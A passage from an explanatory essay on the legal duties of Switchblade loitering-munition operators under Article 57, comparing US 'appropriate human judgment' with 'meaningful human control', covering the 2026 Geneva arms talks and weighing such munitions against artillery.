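But the wave-off also makes the duty more demanding. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. A howitzer crew cannot break this rule by failing to recall a shell, because it has no way to recall one, but a Switchblade operator can call off the strike for most of the dive. If a bus pulls up beside the truck eight seconds before impact and the operator sees it but carries on, the operator may have broken the law.

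An operator might try to avoid the duty by looking away after committing to the strike, since nothing can "become apparent" to someone who isn't watching. This defense should fail if the operator looked away on purpose, because Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians. An operator who glanced down to answer the radio is harder to judge. The treaty doesn't specify how closely a person has to watch a screen, and a military that fields weapons with a wave-off ought to settle this in training.

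Article 57 also requires people who plan an attack to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons, in order to minimize harm to civilians. A commander who has both a howitzer and a Switchblade, and wants to hit a truck near a village, may therefore have to choose the Switchblade. This requirement counters any incentive armies might have to prefer weapons they can't call off because those weapons carry fewer legal duties.

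### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the American delegation said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment does not require manual control, since a commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon. American officials also argue that autonomy can help carry out a commander's intent and reduce harm to civilians. For example, a target tracker could do this by staying on the right truck more reliably than a nervous gunner.

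Watts calls the American standard "ambiguous and possibly elastic". Some elasticity is useful because the same policy has to cover both a Phalanx gun that defends a ship from missiles and a Switchblade used to find and attack trucks. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what would violate the standard.

Article 36 and other campaigners instead want a minimum standard that would apply to every country. A 2016 paper for Article 36 by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes lists what meaningful human control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user must have accurate information about the weapon, the goal and the surroundings. A person must make a timely judgment and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result.

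The two standards differ mainly in timing and in who sets the limit. Under the American standard, a sound decision before the attack can be enough, and American officials decide what is appropriate. Meaningful human control also depends on what people can know and do during the attack. The British government draws on the wording of both when it opposes systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Neither standard specifies how long a person must supervise an attack.

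### The UN talks in November 2026

Countries have tried to settle the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. Many governments have favored banning autonomous weapons that people cannot control and regulating the rest. Such rules would be unlikely to ban an ordinary Switchblade, although limits on autonomous functions could affect its newer software.

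A week-long review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, describes an all-night session that ended just before 5 a.m. More than 100 countries had pushed for a new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a campaign to negotiate one within a year.

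The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block the rest. The conference settled for asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. Talks will continue until 2028, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Stanciuc writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blame both Russia and the United States. Both accounts could be right if the two countries opposed a binding treaty and Russia's objections decided the final session. Either way, no treaty on autonomous weapons will soon define how much control Ukrainian crews need, though they still have to follow the existing laws of war, including Article 57.

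### An operator who loses the picture

Suppose an operator correctly identifies a Russian fuel truck, checks the road around it and commits to a dive. The screen immediately goes blank and commands stop reaching the munition, which hits the truck nine seconds later.

The attack meets the American standard fairly easily. A person selected the truck after looking at it, and the munition did what that person intended. If the munition had killed a cyclist who arrived during the dive, the attack could still have met the standard, provided the operator had taken appropriate care beforehand.

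The standard of meaningful human control is harder to apply here. The operator had good information and made a timely judgment but lost the ability to intervene. Even with a working link, the operator could have intervened only during the first 3.5 seconds of the dive.

It makes more sense to ask whether the operator had enough control over the attack as a whole than to judge those 3.5 seconds alone. On a strict reading, the attack fails the standard during those seconds, but so does almost every bullet and shell, since nobody can call them back, and few campaigners object to rifles on those grounds. The attack should pass Article 36's test of area and duration, because a nine-second dive at a truck the operator has just examined is a small amount of independent operation.

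Now suppose the operator was unsure whose truck it was and committed to get a closer look, expecting to wave off if it was the wrong one. The screen goes blank at the same moment, and the truck again turns out to be Russian. The two attacks would look the same to an observer, but in this one nobody made an informed decision to destroy the truck, and the operator was right by luck. The attack fails the standard of meaningful human control. It should fail the American standard too, because it is hard to see how a guess could count as appropriate judgment. The Switchblade would still be a semi-autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, however.

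The link is lost in both cases, so the important question is whether the operator would have committed to the attack knowing that a wave-off might be impossible. Where jamming is common, crews should commit only to attacks they would accept with that risk. Operators would then finish identifying the target before committing, and the wave-off would protect people against changes nobody could have foreseen. Crews would have to forgo some good attacks under this rule, especially with a poor camera.

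The operator's duties also depend on which part of the link has failed. If the video fails but commands still get through, a reconnaissance crew might warn the operator by radio that a bus is approaching. The operator would then know of the danger and be able to act, so Article 57 could require a wave-off even though the operator can't see the bus. If commands fail too, the operator can do nothing, and an investigator would have to ask instead whether it was reasonable to commit to the attack so close to a road while Russian jammers were active.

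### The comparison with artillery

Many people who find Switchblade troubling accept artillery, whose crews usually never see what they hit. If a howitzer crew 15 kilometers away fires at the same truck, the shell takes about 40 seconds to arrive, and nobody can stop it. A satellite-guided shell lands closer to its aim point than an ordinary one when GPS works, but the crew can't call it back either.

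| Attack | Time in which nobody can respond to a change | Distance a person can walk | Distance a car can travel at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 with a working link | 5.5 seconds | 8 m | 75 m |
| Switchblade 300 that loses its link at the start of a nine-second dive | 9 seconds | 13 m | 125 m |
| Howitzer shell | 40 seconds | 58 m | 555 m |
| Phoenix Ghost Disruptor with no radio link, 300 km from its target | 2 hours 15 minutes | 12 km | 110 km |

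Even without its video link, the Switchblade leaves much less time for a bystander to walk or drive into danger than a howitzer does. Its blast is also far smaller. A howitzer shell carries several kilograms of explosive, and an unguided shell can easily land tens of meters from its aim point, so the crew may need to fire many rounds.

Comparing Switchblade with artillery is unfair to artillery if it considers only the people at the gun. An observer or a drone crew often watches the target and can correct their aim or tell them to stop firing. With a drone overhead, the people directing a howitzer may understand the scene better than a Switchblade operator working from a small, shaky picture, although they cannot call off a shell already in flight.

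Bode and Watts anticipate the argument that loitering munitions distinguish civilians from soldiers better than mortars and rockets do. They answer that, with loitering munitions, decisions about targets are more general and the location of a strike is less certain. This answer is convincing for a weapon that searches an area by itself, but much less so for a Switchblade whose operator picks out one truck and watches the munition dive at it.

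A munition that tracks its target creates one danger that a shell does not. A shell lands near where its crew aimed even if the truck has gone, but a Switchblade follows the truck, so a driver who speeds toward a crowded market may draw the explosion there. The operator can wave off the strike if the link works and there is time, but if the link is lost, the munition's accuracy in following the truck makes the outcome worse.

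Artillery is also not always the alternative to a Switchblade. A Ukrainian crew without one might use an FPV drone or a quadcopter that drops grenades, both of which also give the pilot live video. Or it might hold its fire, which is safer for nearby civilians than using any of these weapons.

The comparison supports using a Switchblade in place of a howitzer against a truck near a village, but it doesn't extend to every American loitering munition. If a Disruptor has no radio link, the people who launch it at a depot 300 kilometers away give up control for more than two hours, about 200 times as long as the howitzer crew does.
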